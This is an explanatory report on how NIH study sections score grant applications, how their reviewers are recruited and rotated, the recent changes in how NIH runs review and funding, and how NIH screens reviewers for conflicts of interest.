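# NIH study sections and rotating peer reviewers in small scientific fields, and whether such panels could review AI

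## What is an NIH study section and how does it reach a score?

A study section is a panel of scientists, mostly from outside government, that scores grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for scientific merit before an NIH institute decides which ones to fund. NIH, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is the US government's medical research agency and calls itself the largest public funder of biomedical research in the world. It has its own laboratories but spends most of its budget on grants to scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes. Its institutes and centers, many of which specialize in a disease, an organ or a stage of life, award the grants.

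In an application, a researcher poses a question, explains why it matters and proposes experiments that might answer it, usually with early results to show that the methods work. Much of this is unpublished, so a rival who read it would learn which ideas the researcher thinks are worth pursuing for the next several years and how far the work has progressed.

Judging such a plan takes people who know the field, and most of them work in it. US law requires peer review (review by other experts) for competing NIH applications, according to NIH's *The Peer Review Process*, and HHS regulations require the panels to consist primarily of nongovernment experts. NIH looks for reviewers among scientists who have received its research grants and asks them to serve when invited, though refusing does not hurt their later applications, according to the NIH text in *Become a reviewer for NIH* (2024), a notice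 from the university SIUE to its researchers.

The scientists who judge applications also submit their own. A scientist may score other people's proposals in February and have a proposal before another panel in June. According to 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, a critique by anonymous current and former NIH staff, more than 25,000 reviewers serve each year, earning $200 per meeting day and spending dozens of hours reading beforehand. The staff describe reviewers as scientists who, first of all, compete for funding to keep their own research going. Each reviewer sees competitors' plans early and helps decide whether those competitors get money.

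### Panels, reviewers and the officer in charge

A standing study section covers a fixed subject and has a core of standing members. NICHD, the NIH institute for child health, tells prospective members to expect to attend three meetings a year for four years, and NIH's *Enhancing Peer Review* also gives 12 meetings as a typical full term. Temporary reviewers, also called ad hoc reviewers, join for a single meeting when the panel needs their expertise. Most prospective members serve as temporary reviewers first, according to the Center for Scientific Review's *Selection Criteria*, because NIH wants to know whether they are objective and can work in a group.

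A special emphasis panel (SEP) has no standing members. NIH recruits its reviewers for a particular meeting or batch of applications. NIH uses both kinds of panel at the same time. For June 24, 2026, it announced a one-day SEP on metabolic-associated liver diseases and the first day of a two-day meeting of a standing section called Advancing Therapeutics–B.

A scientific review officer (SRO), an NIH staff scientist who does not score applications, runs each panel. According to *Peer Review Process*, a page from NIH's National Institute of Mental Health, the SRO checks that applications are complete, picks the reviewers, manages their conflicts of interest, assigns applications to them and writes up the result. The SRO is the government's official representative at the meeting, must be present throughout and has authority over who attends.

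Accounts differ on how well SROs know the science they oversee. 27 UNIHTED complain that NIH now assigns SROs without regard to their field, so a neuroscientist may end up in a branch that reviews heart disease, but they give no figures. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, maintains that NIH has kept its review staff's expertise because most of the staff moved when NIH reorganized. Both could be true, since people can keep their expertise and still be assigned to the wrong branch. The complaint matters most in a field with few experts, where an SRO from another field has to rely on those experts to identify one another.

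### The size of the system

Jacobson is acting director of the Center for Scientific Review (CSR), the NIH unit that runs the study sections. CSR reviewed 66,697 applications in 2024, or 77 percent of the NIH total. Twenty-three institutes and centers reviewed the rest, about 20,000, through their own branches, the largest of which handled 4,373. NIH moved all of these reviews into CSR by June 2025. Jacobson estimates that this adds about 30,000 applications a year, which is more than the branches reviewed in 2024, so the estimate presumably includes growth in submissions or counts some categories differently.

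Submissions have grown. NIH (2025) expected nearly 100,000 applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and its Center for Scientific Review (CSR) had 465 scientific review officers to handle them. Many standing sections now need at least one special emphasis panel every round for the overflow, so CSR plans to charter 52 new standing sections.

### From submission to preliminary scores

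Suppose a biologist submits an R01, NIH's standard grant for a single research project. CSR staff send it first to a cluster of related study sections and then to the section whose published guidelines best fit its topic. NIH also assigns it to an institute that might fund it. The SRO then gives it to at least three panel members, which is the legal minimum, as NIH staff explained in a 2023 talk. A clinical trial or other complex project may get five to seven. The applicant does not learn which members were assigned.

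A member of a large standing section may have ten or more applications to read. NCCIH, the NIH center for complementary and integrative health, tells reviewers on its small specialist panels to expect three or four.

Each assigned reviewer writes a critique and gives a preliminary overall impact score, a whole number from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The score expresses how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. Reviewers reach it by way of three factors, which NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* introduced for most research project grants due on or after January 25, 2025:

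- Importance of the Research covers the significance and novelty of the work. Reviewers score it from 1 to 9.
- Rigor and Feasibility covers the methods, and whether the team can carry them out in the time proposed. Reviewers score this from 1 to 9 as well.
- Expertise and Resources covers the investigators and their institution. Reviewers only judge whether these are sufficient for the project, and must explain any gap.

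Before 2025, reviewers scored five criteria separately, including the investigator and the institution. NIH worried that famous names were getting better scores because of their reputations, and it hoped that replacing those two scores with a yes-or-no judgment would reduce the effect. It also wanted reviewers to think harder about whether a project was worth doing. Reviewers weigh the factors as they see fit rather than averaging the factor scores, but the score for importance limits how good the overall score can be.

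Jacobson used a regression to estimate how strongly each criterion moves the overall score when the others stay fixed. It covered about 31,000 preliminary reviews from a round under the old system and about as many from the first round under the new one. Under the old system, methods counted most, with a standardized weight of 0.65, against 0.25 for significance and 0.09 for innovation. Under the new system, methods had a weight of 0.56 and importance 0.46. Part of that shift comes from the rule that lets importance cap the overall score, which ties the two scores together whatever reviewers think.

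The regression results are less reassuring about reputation. Even under the old system, the investigator score had a weight of only 0.05 and the institution's score 0.01. If a famous name helped an applicant, it probably did so by making the science look more important or the methods more convincing, and reviewers still score both.

### Which applications the panel discusses

Panels use the preliminary scores to choose which applications to discuss. They used to discuss roughly the better half, but now discuss about a third.

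NIH introduced the cut as an emergency measure after a 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 hit at the height of its fall review round. When staff came back on November 13, more than 32,000 applications were waiting. NIH told most panels to discuss only the top 30 to 35 percent and to label the middle third "competitive but not discussed," though institutes can still fund applications from that group. The measure was first set to last through the May 2026 round, and NIH then extended it to the October round. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), dated September 8, kept the cut in place for the January 2027 round, although 27 UNIHTED had expected in mid-2026 that panels would go back to discussing about half in the new fiscal year. NIH already had more than 35,000 applications for the January round, above the record of 33,640 from the May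 round. The cut was still in place as of December 2026, though the notice still refers to 50 percent as the usual share.

This gives the three assigned reviewers more power than they had before. If all three give an application a 2, its preliminary average is 2.0. If one gives it a 5 instead, the average worsens to 3.0, which could easily put the application below the cutoff for discussion. According to NIAID's *First-Level Peer Review*, a 2017 page from the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, any reviewer could ask the panel to discuss an application that the scores had ruled out. But someone has to care enough to ask, and usually only three people have read the application closely.

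### The meeting and the vote

The meetings are closed to the public, and almost all have taken place by video since the pandemic. After the shutdown, CSR rescheduled 567 meetings involving 18,900 reviewers and more than 30,000 applications, an average of about 33 reviewers and a little over 50 applications per meeting.

Members with a conflict of interest leave before the panel discusses the application. The assigned reviewers then explain their scores, and the rest of the panel asks questions. The chair, one of the scientists, keeps order and sums up in about a minute. In *The Role of Study Section Chair*, a training talk, Reed (2024), then CSR's deputy director, suggested that a good discussion can cover a lot of ground in 15 minutes. He told chairs to aim for clarity and not to force a consensus. He also advised them generally not to read the applications and critiques in advance, reasoning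 that if the chair can't follow an assigned reviewer's explanation, others probably can't either.

After the discussion, the assigned reviewers enter final scores that the rest of the panel can see. Everyone else then votes privately, and all votes count equally. According to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, NIH averages the votes, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten. An average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13, and final scores range from 10 to 90.

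If 23 members of a 30-voter panel give an application a 2 and the other seven give it a 3, the average is 2.23 and the final score is 22. Changing one of those 2s to a 5 raises the score only to 23, so a single hostile or friendly vote barely affects the result. An assigned reviewer who wants to sink or save an application at this stage has to persuade the 27 voters who weren't assigned to it, most of whom know the proposal mainly from what the three assigned reviewers have told them. Reed argued that these other members still add something, since judging the basic design of a study often doesn't take deep technical knowledge. That seems right for many proposals, but less so for very specialized ones.

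R01s and some other grants also get a percentile, which ranks the application against others. According to NIH's 2004 page *Referral & Review*, NIH compared each application with everything the same study section had reviewed in the current round and the two before it, so applications gained no advantage from being reviewed by a panel that scored generously. A special emphasis panel (SEP) is recruited for one meeting and has no earlier scores for comparison, so NIH used the parent study section's scores if at least 30 percent of the SEP's reviewers were current or recent members of that section.

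### From the score to a decision

The SRO sends the applicant a summary statement with the written critiques and, if the panel discussed the application, the final score and the main points behind it. Since the shutdown, a bulleted list and a sentence on how much the panel agreed have replaced the SRO's narrative account of the discussion.

The application then goes to the advisory council of the institute that might fund it, a body of scientists and members of the public. An institute can fund only applications that both the study section and the council have recommended. NIAID's *Second-Level Review* describes the council stage as a smaller hurdle, not a second scientific review. At NIAID, the council looks at problems such as unresolved concerns about human subjects. If a well-scored application has no such problems, three council members can review it in advance. Institute staff draw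 up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision and does not have to follow the order of the scores.

Small differences in score now matter a great deal. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH-funded scientist who serves on study sections, reports that the overall success rate fell from about 20 percent in recent years to about 13 percent in fiscal year 2025. The rate fell mainly because NIH changed how it pays for multi-year grants. Before the change, an application in roughly the best 9 percent could count on funding, but in 2025 only those in the best 4 percent could, and many with single-digit percentiles were not funded.

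NIH may soon stop releasing final scores. In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), published in August, the agency proposed sorting applications into "most competitive" (the top 25 percent), "competitive" (the next 25 percent) and "not discussed," partly because peer review scores are estimates that distinguish imperfectly between applications. Panel members would still vote from 1 to 9, but neither the applicant nor the institute's staff, director and council would see the final score. Comments closed on October 13, and in early November DrugMonkey was still describing the plan as a proposal.

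## How are members chosen and rotated, and who has the last word?

The three assigned reviewers largely determine whether a panel discusses an application, so it matters a lot who picks the panel. The scientific review officer (SRO) recruits members, but a series of officials, ending with the NIH Director, must approve each nominee for a standing seat.

### Selection and nomination

The Center for Scientific Review requires members to be recognized authorities and active scientists, and each panel to include people from different parts of the country. Scientific review officers (SROs) put expertise first when they assemble a roster, but the most important qualities in an individual reviewer are fairness and objectivity.

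The other criteria are mostly about the mix of members. CSR considers too many senior scientists as much of a problem as too few. It wants generalists, who can judge whether a project matters, alongside specialists, who can judge whether it would work. If a panel covers several disciplines, the SRO looks for people who bridge them, to keep factions from forming.

Until January 2025 the criteria also asked for diversity of gender, race and ethnicity. According to 27 UNIHTED, a group of anonymous current and former NIH staff, CSR dropped those words within two weeks of the presidential inauguration, and SROs may no longer discuss their efforts to recruit diverse panels. CSR had previously emphasized this recruitment. In early 2023 women held 45 percent of standing seats and made up 34 percent of the lead investigators on CSR's applications, according to *CSR Advisory Council Update*, which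 Byrnes (2023) presented to the council as CSR's director.

To find candidates, an SRO reads recent papers, goes to conferences and looks up who has won grants. The SRO can also ask current and former members, institute staff, institute advisory councils and scientific societies for names, and scientists can send in their own CVs. Several of these methods depend on people who are already insiders, and CSR warns SROs that relying on past members can over-represent one group of scientists.

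Once a year, usually after trying candidates out as temporary reviewers, the SRO sends in a nomination package: a slate of names, each nominee's CV and record of grants and reviewing, the reasons for choosing them, and a letter on the panel's scientific needs and its balance of seniority and geography. The package goes through these steps:

1. The SRO's branch chief and then the division director approve it.
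2. CSR's committee management office checks it.
3. Staff at the institutes that the panel serves comment on it.
4. The CSR director approves it.
5. NIH's central committee management office evaluates it.
6. The NIH Director signs it.

An official who rejects the package sends it back to the SRO, who revises and resubmits it. NIH can also decide that a particular person may not serve. CSR says the process is cumbersome but has proved effective, though it gives no figures.

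Since about 2020, CSR has also had a process for considering outside comments on slates and individual reviewers (Seger 2024, *Advisory Council Updated on Strategies to Enhance NIH Peer Review*).

All of this applies only to standing members. Temporary reviewers don't go on the slate, and CSR says they often make up a significant share of the people at a meeting.

### Terms and rotation

Standing members serve four-year terms and meet three times a year. A quarter of them leave each year, so a section with 24 seats replaces six people annually and its whole membership every four years. Former members must wait at least a year before serving a second term. Nobody can sit on a study section and an institute's advisory council at the same time, so different people carry out the two stages of review.

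These departures take planning, because if the only two members who understand a technique leave in the same year, the panel can no longer judge work that uses it.

In 2009 NIH began allowing members to serve six years at two meetings a year, which it hoped would help it recruit and keep good reviewers. *Procedures for Implementing Six-Year Terms for Members of Initial/Integrated Review Groups* (Spaeth, 2009) required that the panel's charter allow the longer term, that the member agree to it, and that rotation stay fairly balanced. Six-year members attend 12 meetings in total, the same as four-year members, but they have a say in the field for two years longer. If everyone chose the six-year term, only a sixth of the panel would change each year.

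At a *Professional Society Consultation Meeting* (2007), NIH described the problem that rotation is meant to limit. Reviewers draw on the same pool of money as the people they judge, so they have an interest in the outcome. The best scientists also often created their field's prevailing ideas, so they are likely to defend those ideas against newcomers. A fixed term limits how long any one group can act on that interest or defend those ideas. Spreading the work over more people should also help, and the number of reviewers grew from 1,800 in 1987 to between 18,000 and 20,000 by about 2006.

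### Reviewers who never really leave

The term limit applies to standing seats. It doesn't stop a scientist whose term has ended from returning as a temporary reviewer or joining special emphasis panels, which have no terms.

The Center for Scientific Review's *CSR Update* (2024) reports roughly 1,200 review meetings, about 550 of standing sections and about 650 of special emphasis panels. So more than half of CSR's meetings had no standing members to rotate, though their share of applications may be different if the special panels are smaller.

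Since taking over the institutes' reviews, CSR has also set up 66 recurring special emphasis panels, 42 for career and training awards and 24 for large multi-part projects. The term rules don't prevent an SRO from inviting the same people to one of these panels every time. The 52 new standing sections that CSR plans will favor turnover, since their members will serve limited terms.

*Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, in the version that Reed presented in March 2026 as CSR's acting director, included a count of how often people had reviewed over 12 years, or 36 rounds:

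| Meetings served in 12 years | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| 1 to 36 | 95.8% |
| 37 to 72 | 3.7% |
| 73 or more | 0.5% |

A full term is 12 meetings, so someone in the last group has served the equivalent of at least six terms in 12 years, an average of more than two meetings per round. According to Seger, most reviewers served at only one to five meetings over such a period.

An earlier count covered 24,642 people who had reviewed for CSR in the previous two years. ASBMB's *CSR reviews its reviewers*, citing a post by Byrnes, reported that 94 percent were in the lowest group and 5 percent in the middle one, which leaves about 1 percent at the top. If the pool is still about that size, 0.5 percent is about 125 people. That's very few across all of NIH, but they could have a lot of influence if several of them work in the same narrow area. CSR's totals don't show whether they do.

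Reed also warned, on the slide about heavy service, that people guilty of review tampering were disproportionately common among those with very high service. The slide gave no numbers, and the pattern, though concerning, has at least two possible explanations. Heavy reviewers might tamper more because they have built up relationships and come to feel that the panel is theirs. Or they might tamper at the same rate per meeting as everyone else but attend more meetings, which gives them more chances to tamper and get caught. Limiting service would reduce tampering in the first case, but in the second it would mostly spread the same amount over more people. A rate per meeting would help to tell these apart, but CSR didn't present one.

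### The limit on excessive service

NIH had encouraged some of this frequent reviewing. In 2008 it began letting standing members submit their own grant applications after the usual deadlines, a privilege called continuous submission. In 2009 it offered the same privilege for a year to anyone who had reviewed six times in 18 months, a faster pace than a standing member's three meetings a year. Some scientists responded by reviewing as often as they could.

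CSR's Advisory Council, a group of outside scientists, voted unanimously to drop the offer, and NIH announced its end in January 2020. Illinois Tech's *Update of NIH Continuous Submission Policy* reports NIH's explanation that the policy had encouraged excessive service and so given some reviewers "disproportionate influence." Ending the offer removed a reward for reviewing too much but did not limit the number of meetings a reviewer could attend. CSR also used guidance and training to get SROs to search more widely for reviewers.

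Reed said in a presentation that excessively high service had been almost eliminated compared with six years before. That may be right, but a 12-year count is a poor way to check because it includes meetings from before the change. Yearly counts would be more informative.

SROs had other people to ask. Of the 22,608 scientists who held an active R01 at the start of 2020, 18 percent, or about 4,000, had not reviewed in 12 years, and another 30 percent had reviewed one to five times, according to Harvard Medical School's *Noni Byrnes Director, NIH Center for Scientific Review*. These totals cover all of biomedicine, so they don't show that any particular specialty had other reviewers available.

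The mix of ranks changed more. CSR had advised that at least half of each committee be full professors, to give panels enough experience. Many study sections took this as an instruction to favor full professors and left out mid-career scientists, and CSR dropped the guidance. Full professors fell from 73.5 percent of appointed members in 2019 to 45.5 percent in 2024, while associate professors rose from 20.7 to 43.8 percent and assistant professors from 0.5 to 7.7 percent. Nearly all of the shift had happened by 2023.

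More people now get a turn at what CSR calls gatekeeping, but they may not be less self-interested. A mid-career scientist who needs the next grant to keep a laboratory open may feel the competition more sharply than a professor who already has three grants.

### Does turnover make reviews better?

No study seems to isolate the effect of turnover on scores, favoritism or the quality of the science that NIH funds. Such a study would be hard to do because every standing section rotates under much the same rules, leaving no panels without rotation for comparison. CSR has also changed many things at once. Byrnes noted that the effects of the simplified scoring framework are difficult to separate from those of more diverse committees, training against bias and efforts to attract new applicants. The same changes would complicate any before-and-after study of turnover. Researchers might be able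 to compare panels with many six-year members to panels on four-year terms, if enough people took the longer option.

Turnover also has drawbacks. An applicant who revises a rejected proposal to satisfy one set of reviewers may find that the next set has different objections. I think rotation is at most a sensible precaution against entrenchment, and nobody has measured how well it works.

Rotation also doesn't change the panel's subject. If a section covers one narrow topic, each new group of members will probably come from the people who work on that topic and think it important. To address this, the Center for Scientific Review (CSR) examines every section about once every five years through a program described in its *Evaluating Panel Quality in Review (ENQUIRE)*. Outside scientists look at whether the section's subject is still current, and an NIH panel looks at scoring trends and how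 the meetings run. CSR can then merge, split or close sections. Byrnes listed closing or merging "smaller, boutique panels" among the usual results. CSR also follows up on reports of rival "camps" within a field.

### Who controls the panels

The Center for Scientific Review (CSR) needed approval from both its Advisory Council and the NIH Director's office before it could redraw its study sections. In March 2024 the council voted unanimously for a plan to reorganize ten sections in the behavioral and social sciences (Center for Scientific Review, 2024). At the same meeting, which the public could watch by video, the council welcomed a proposed way to evaluate reviewers. One member worried that it gave too little weight to scientific expertise, and CSR's leaders defended the proposal.

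NIH abolished the council on April 1, 2025, but CSR's ENQUIRE page, last updated that July, still listed the council's approval as a required step. 27 UNIHTED argue that CSR can now make drastic changes alone and that outside scientists have lost their forum for influencing it. Other federal bodies have lost advisers too. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* that hundreds of outside experts have been dismissed since President Trump took office.

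The council only ever advised, so ending it didn't transfer any formal power. But NIH lost a group of outsiders to whom CSR had to explain itself in public.

By then NIH was already moving all peer review into CSR, a plan it had announced on March 6, 2025. NIH was under orders to find savings, and each review cost less at CSR than at any institute. It also wanted consistency, because 24 offices had been applying the same policies in different ways.

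27 UNIHTED call the cost comparison misleading because it counted applications without allowing for the complicated multi-part projects that the institutes handled. They also object to how NIH made the decision, which they attribute to three people, two of whom left the agency soon afterwards. Before the merger, a committee of review directors from across NIH advised on policy changes and the institute directors had to approve them, but CSR no longer needs the committee's advice or the directors' approval.

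NIH's case for centralization has some merit. An institute that both recruits the panel and chooses which applications to fund has two chances to get the result it wants, and centralization separates those jobs. The drawback is that one director is now responsible for every slate of reviewers.

### Rewards for serving

Standing members kept continuous submission after 2020, and in September 2024 a working group of the Advisory Council proposed letting them keep it for the rest of the year in which their terms ended. In a March 31 notice, NIH (2026) instead ended the privilege, explaining that reviewers had been submitting as much as nine weeks after the deadline, which slowed the sorting and review of applications. Reviewers can now submit up to two weeks late if they attend a review or advisory meeting within four weeks of the due date.

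NIH's reason is plausible, but the new rule treats a one-time reviewer and a four-year member alike. 27 UNIHTED point out that this removes an incentive to commit to a full term. They give no figures on refusals, and scientists have other reasons to serve, such as seeing how reviewers think. But if fewer scientists accept full terms as a result, SROs will have to rely more on temporary reviewers, who have no terms and don't go through the nomination chain.

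### How much the scores count

NIH has also changed what happens after the panel votes. About half of the institutes used to set a payline, a score or percentile that an application generally had to reach to get money. Under the Unified Funding Strategy, which NIH (2025) announced in November 2025, institutes no longer rely on paylines. They consider the written reviews along with their own priorities, their budgets, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of grants. Institute directors still decide which applications to fund.

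NIH leaders defended the strategy in *Understanding NIH's Unified Funding Strategy*, a webinar that NIH (2026) held in August. Jon Lorsch, the deputy director who oversees outside grants, gave the example of two applications, one scored 3 by all three reviewers and the other scored 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, both could end up with a final score of 30. A payline treats them alike, although one reviewer strongly favored the second application and another strongly opposed it. Lorsch argued that NIH makes better use of what reviewers know by reading the full reviews.

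This is a good argument for reading the reviews, but the emergency changes after the shutdown leave staff with less of the panel's reasoning to read.

Nora Volkow, who directs NIH's drug abuse institute, said that when a stimulus package provided extra money, the institute funded applications that had just missed the cutoff and later found no difference between these and the ones that had made it. So scores probably don't distinguish well between applications with similar scores. The comparison can't show whether scores distinguish good applications from bad ones, because it included only applications near the cutoff.

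The August 2026 proposal would go further and hide final scores from everyone who acts on them. NIH argues that using three broad categories instead would keep staff from putting too much weight on a number, and that the National Science Foundation and other federal funders already work in a similar way. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) replied that the change would make peer review more of an "eligibility screen" and make it harder for the public to see when funding departs from the panel's judgment.

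The top category would hold 25 percent of applications, but the recent success rate is about 13 percent. Even if NIH funded only applications in that category, it would have to turn down roughly half of them, and the people choosing wouldn't know which ones the panel had liked best.

The blogger DrugMonkey suspects that NIH already chose grants in a similar way in fiscal year 2026. DrugMonkey looked up one study section's results and found that few applications had been funded, but recalled that many more had scored in the single digits. This evidence covers only one panel and relies partly on memory, and a shortage of money would produce a similar pattern.

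Some critics expect political appointees to fill the gap, and 27 UNIHTED cite a proposed government-wide regulation that would have senior appointees review discretionary grants before agencies issue them. In the August webinar, Lorsch was asked about political interference and said that the NIH Director still delegates funding decisions to the institute directors. But the Director's superiors can change that. Mogensen reports in *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge* that scientists have since warned that an order giving appointees power over grants would "upend" American science.

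### Capture by peers and control from above

Rotation protects against a circle of scientists holding seats long enough to steer money toward their friends and favorite theories, but not against the influence of the NIH Director, who approves every slate of members. It could even make that influence easier to exercise. With a quarter of the seats opening each year, a Director who approved only congenial nominees would replace half of a panel in two years and all of it in four, without dismissing anyone.

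27 UNIHTED allege that some advisory councils now include allies of the administration who lack the right expertise, but they don't allege that NIH has packed study sections. NIH wouldn't need to, because both stages of peer review are only advisory, and an institute director who dislikes a panel's ranking can fund something else.

The checks on that power come from outside the panel. At CSR, NIH has eliminated two of them, the advisers who questioned officials in public and the separate offices that had to agree to rule changes. It has also proposed to withhold the third, the scores that an institute's council can compare with the list of grants.

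## How does NIH screen reviewers for conflicts of interest?

Panel members will have friends, former students and rivals among the applicants, so NIH checks each reviewer against each application and keeps reviewers away from any they might not judge fairly. The basic rules are in 42 CFR Part 52h, the HHS regulation on NIH peer review. NIH's guidance fills in the details, and the scientific review officer (SRO) applies them.

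### Real and apparent conflicts

Under the HHS definition, a reviewer has a real conflict of interest if they know of a financial or other interest in an application and that interest is likely to bias their evaluation. There is only an appearance of a conflict if the interest probably wouldn't bias the reviewer but would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality.

Some interests always count as real conflicts. One is a direct financial benefit of any amount from the application, according to NIH's *Revised Policy for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Initial Peer Review* (2012). Another is more than $10,000 a year from the applicant's institution or the lead investigator, counting fees, honoraria and the current value of any stock the reviewer already owns. HHS also treats a salaried job at the applicant's institution, or negotiations for one, as a real conflict.

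A disqualifying interest held by a reviewer's parent, spouse, domestic partner, son or daughter counts as the reviewer's own. The same applies to professional associates, meaning any colleague, mentor or student with whom the reviewer is working or has worked in the past three years. The regulation doesn't list siblings, though NIH (2005) included them in an information sheet for reviewers.

HHS first proposed a limit of $5,000, but its final rule (Federal Register, 2004) set the limit at $10,000 to match an existing HHS rule. HHS wanted scientists to be able to accept a fee for an occasional talk or consultation without being disqualified as reviewers. One commenter had argued that any payment within a year of the review, whatever its size, could look like a conflict. HHS agreed that it might adjust the limit for inflation, but the limit was still $10,000 in 2026. Prices have risen by well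 over half since 2004, so the limit has become stricter in real terms.

HHS added the condition that the reviewer must know about the interest after commenters pointed out that people don't usually ask colleagues about all their finances. The condition makes sense because an interest can't bias a reviewer who doesn't know about it, but it gives reviewers little reason to find out.

A reviewer with a real or apparent conflict of interest cannot take part in reviewing the application unless the NIH Director grants a waiver, which is harder to justify for a real conflict.

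### Why federal ethics law doesn't bind most reviewers

Some outside experts who advise the US government become special government employees, which makes them subject to federal ethics law, including criminal statutes. Members of NIH's advisory councils have this status, but the 2004 rule made clear that outside scientists on study sections do not.

The Office of Government Ethics suggested that NIH explain why it doesn't treat its reviewers as government employees. HHS answered that a 1985 law required NIH to keep running peer review as it did on November 20 of that year, when reviewers weren't government employees. NIH signed no appointment papers for them and paid them through the same kind of mechanism it uses to fund outside research.

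An outside reviewer can judge an application from another part of their own institution if the two parts are independent enough and the reviewer has no responsibilities that would affect the other part. Under the 2012 policy, the University of California's campuses counted as separate, and so did Johns Hopkins's schools of engineering and of arts and sciences, even though they share a campus, but two departments within the same school did not. The exception doesn't cover federal employees, who can fill up to a quarter of a panel's seats but made up only about 1 percent of reviewers in 2004.

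HHS described the change as a more practical view of the complicated relationships among scientists. The looser rule makes many more reviewers available, but it depends on professors not caring much whether another school at their university wins a grant.

Outside reviewers still face some legal risk. On the form NIH (2011) approved, they certified under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge, they had disclosed all their conflicts.

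### Which ties count

NIH last updated its guidance on November 16, 2026. An out-of-meeting conflict bars a reviewer from the whole panel. An out-of-room conflict bars a reviewer from seeing, discussing or scoring one application, but they can take part in the rest of the meeting. The table shows how NIH usually treats common ties in grant reviews. A "major role" means contributing substantially to the project's science.

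| The reviewer's tie | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Has a major role in the application | Out of the meeting |
| Would receive money directly if NIH funded it | Out of the meeting |
| Sits on an NIH advisory council | Out of the meeting |
| Has an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000 | Out of the room |
| Works at the same institution, or the same part of a large one, as someone with a major role | Out of the room |
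| Collaborated, published or applied for a grant with such a person in the past 3 years | Out of the room |
| Was such a person's adviser or trainee in the past 10 years | Out of the room |
| Wrote a letter of support, or sits on the project's advisory board | Out of the room |
| Is interviewing, or recently interviewed, at that person's institution | Out of the room |
| Co-wrote a review article, commentary or conference report with such a person | No conflict |
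| Shares a paper with such a person that has a very large number of authors | No conflict |
| Belongs to the same research network, or contributes to the same database | No conflict |
| Works in the same scientific area | No conflict |

The 10-year period for advisers and trainees is longer than the three years in the regulation, which lists mentors and students alongside other colleagues. NIH's 2012 policy also used three years for people the reviewer had trained. The longer period seems reasonable because an adviser may keep promoting a former student's career long after they stop publishing together, and the student's success reflects well on the adviser.

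The ties that NIH doesn't count as conflicts are common in modern biology, where a genetics paper can have hundreds of authors. If every shared paper or database created a conflict, a few large projects could disqualify most of a field.

NIH is stricter when it reviews contract proposals. Any conflict with one proposal normally keeps a reviewer out of the whole meeting, because the proposals are usually competing for the same work and the reviewer could help a friend by marking down the others.

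### One reviewer and four applications

Suppose Ruth Hallam, a cell biologist, agrees to serve as a temporary reviewer at one meeting in February 2027. She has some connection to four of the applications.

The first application names her as a consultant who would receive $2,000 a year. She has a major role and would benefit financially, so she can't serve on the panel that reviews it. But instead of removing her, the SRO can send the application to another study section, as NIH's review policy officer, Sally Amero, explained in the podcast interview *Conflict of Interest in Peer Review* (2019). Suppose the SRO does this and Hallam stays.

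The second application comes from a researcher who trained in Hallam's laboratory until 2020 and last published with her in 2022. Their last paper together is past the three-year limit on collaboration, but the training is still within its 10-year limit. Hallam therefore can't open the application, and she leaves while the panel discusses and scores it.

The third applicant wrote a review article with the reviewer last year, belongs to the same research network, and works at a university that paid the reviewer $1,500 for a lecture. None of these ties is a conflict by itself, so she can probably review the application. The SRO could still decide that the ties together would make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality.

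The fourth application comes from a laboratory racing Hallam's to work out what the same protein does. She has never met the applicant, so she has no conflict under the guidance. She can read the rival's unpublished results and score the plan, and she might be one of the application's three assigned reviewers. If NIH funds it, the rival may publish before she does.

### How NIH finds conflicts

Screening begins before the SRO has chosen the panel. According to NIH's *Recruitment Phase*, potential reviewers see a list of the people involved in the applications and mark their own conflicts. SROs also look for conflicts as applications come in and record them in NIH's online review system.

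If a reviewer is unsure whether a tie is a conflict of interest, the scientific review officer (SRO) decides. Reviewers who feel they can't be objective must step aside even if their tie isn't on any list of conflicts, but they can't overrule an SRO who thinks they have a conflict.

Each outside reviewer then signs a statement in the review system that they have no conflicts, or that they have conflicts with particular applications and won't review those. Until they sign, they can't submit critiques or scores or read other reviewers' critiques. If they choose "no conflicts" when the system already lists one, a warning appears, but they can dismiss it and certify anyway, according to NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*. If a new conflict comes up before the meeting, they have to sign again.

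Sometimes a reviewer notices a conflict only during the meeting, as Amero said happened at one she ran. The reviewer must tell the SRO immediately, and the SRO then excludes them from the review of that application. NIH has also sent reviewers home or moved the application to another panel.

When their part in the meeting ends, reviewers sign a second statement that they weren't present for discussions of applications with which they had a conflict. The 2011 version covered only conflicts that the reviewer "knowingly" had. Signing makes it harder for reviewers to claim ignorance later, but it doesn't uncover conflicts that both the reviewer and the scientific review officer (SRO) missed.

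Applicants can name people they think have a conflict of interest. NIH considers these claims under its usual standards, but SROs can't tell applicants whether they excluded a particular reviewer, so an applicant who suspects that a hostile scientist scored their proposal has no direct way to check.

### Why a member's own application goes elsewhere

When a standing member applies for a grant, another panel has to review the application, even if the member would leave the room. HHS assumes that people who meet regularly form relationships, so the whole panel may find it hard to be objective about one of its members. The others would be scoring a colleague they expect to see again in about four months.

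When HHS put the rule out for public comment in 2000, two commenters called it too restrictive. They argued that it implied panels were biased toward their own members, put members at a disadvantage and would discourage people from serving. HHS replied in the 2004 final rule that all the available data showed no disadvantage, and made no change. It referred readers to figures on the Center for Scientific Review's website but didn't include them in the notice.

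The 2012 policy extended the rule to any application that gives a member a major role, and to special emphasis panels that meet repeatedly. It also told SROs to watch for applications from anyone who regularly serves on such a panel. The coverage of recurring panels matters more now that CSR runs dozens of them.

The rule doesn't seem to stop a one-time temporary reviewer from having the same panel review their application in a later round. It also doesn't stop two neighboring study sections from reviewing applications from each other's members, which could give each section a reason to be generous to the other.

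### How many conflicts do reviewers report?

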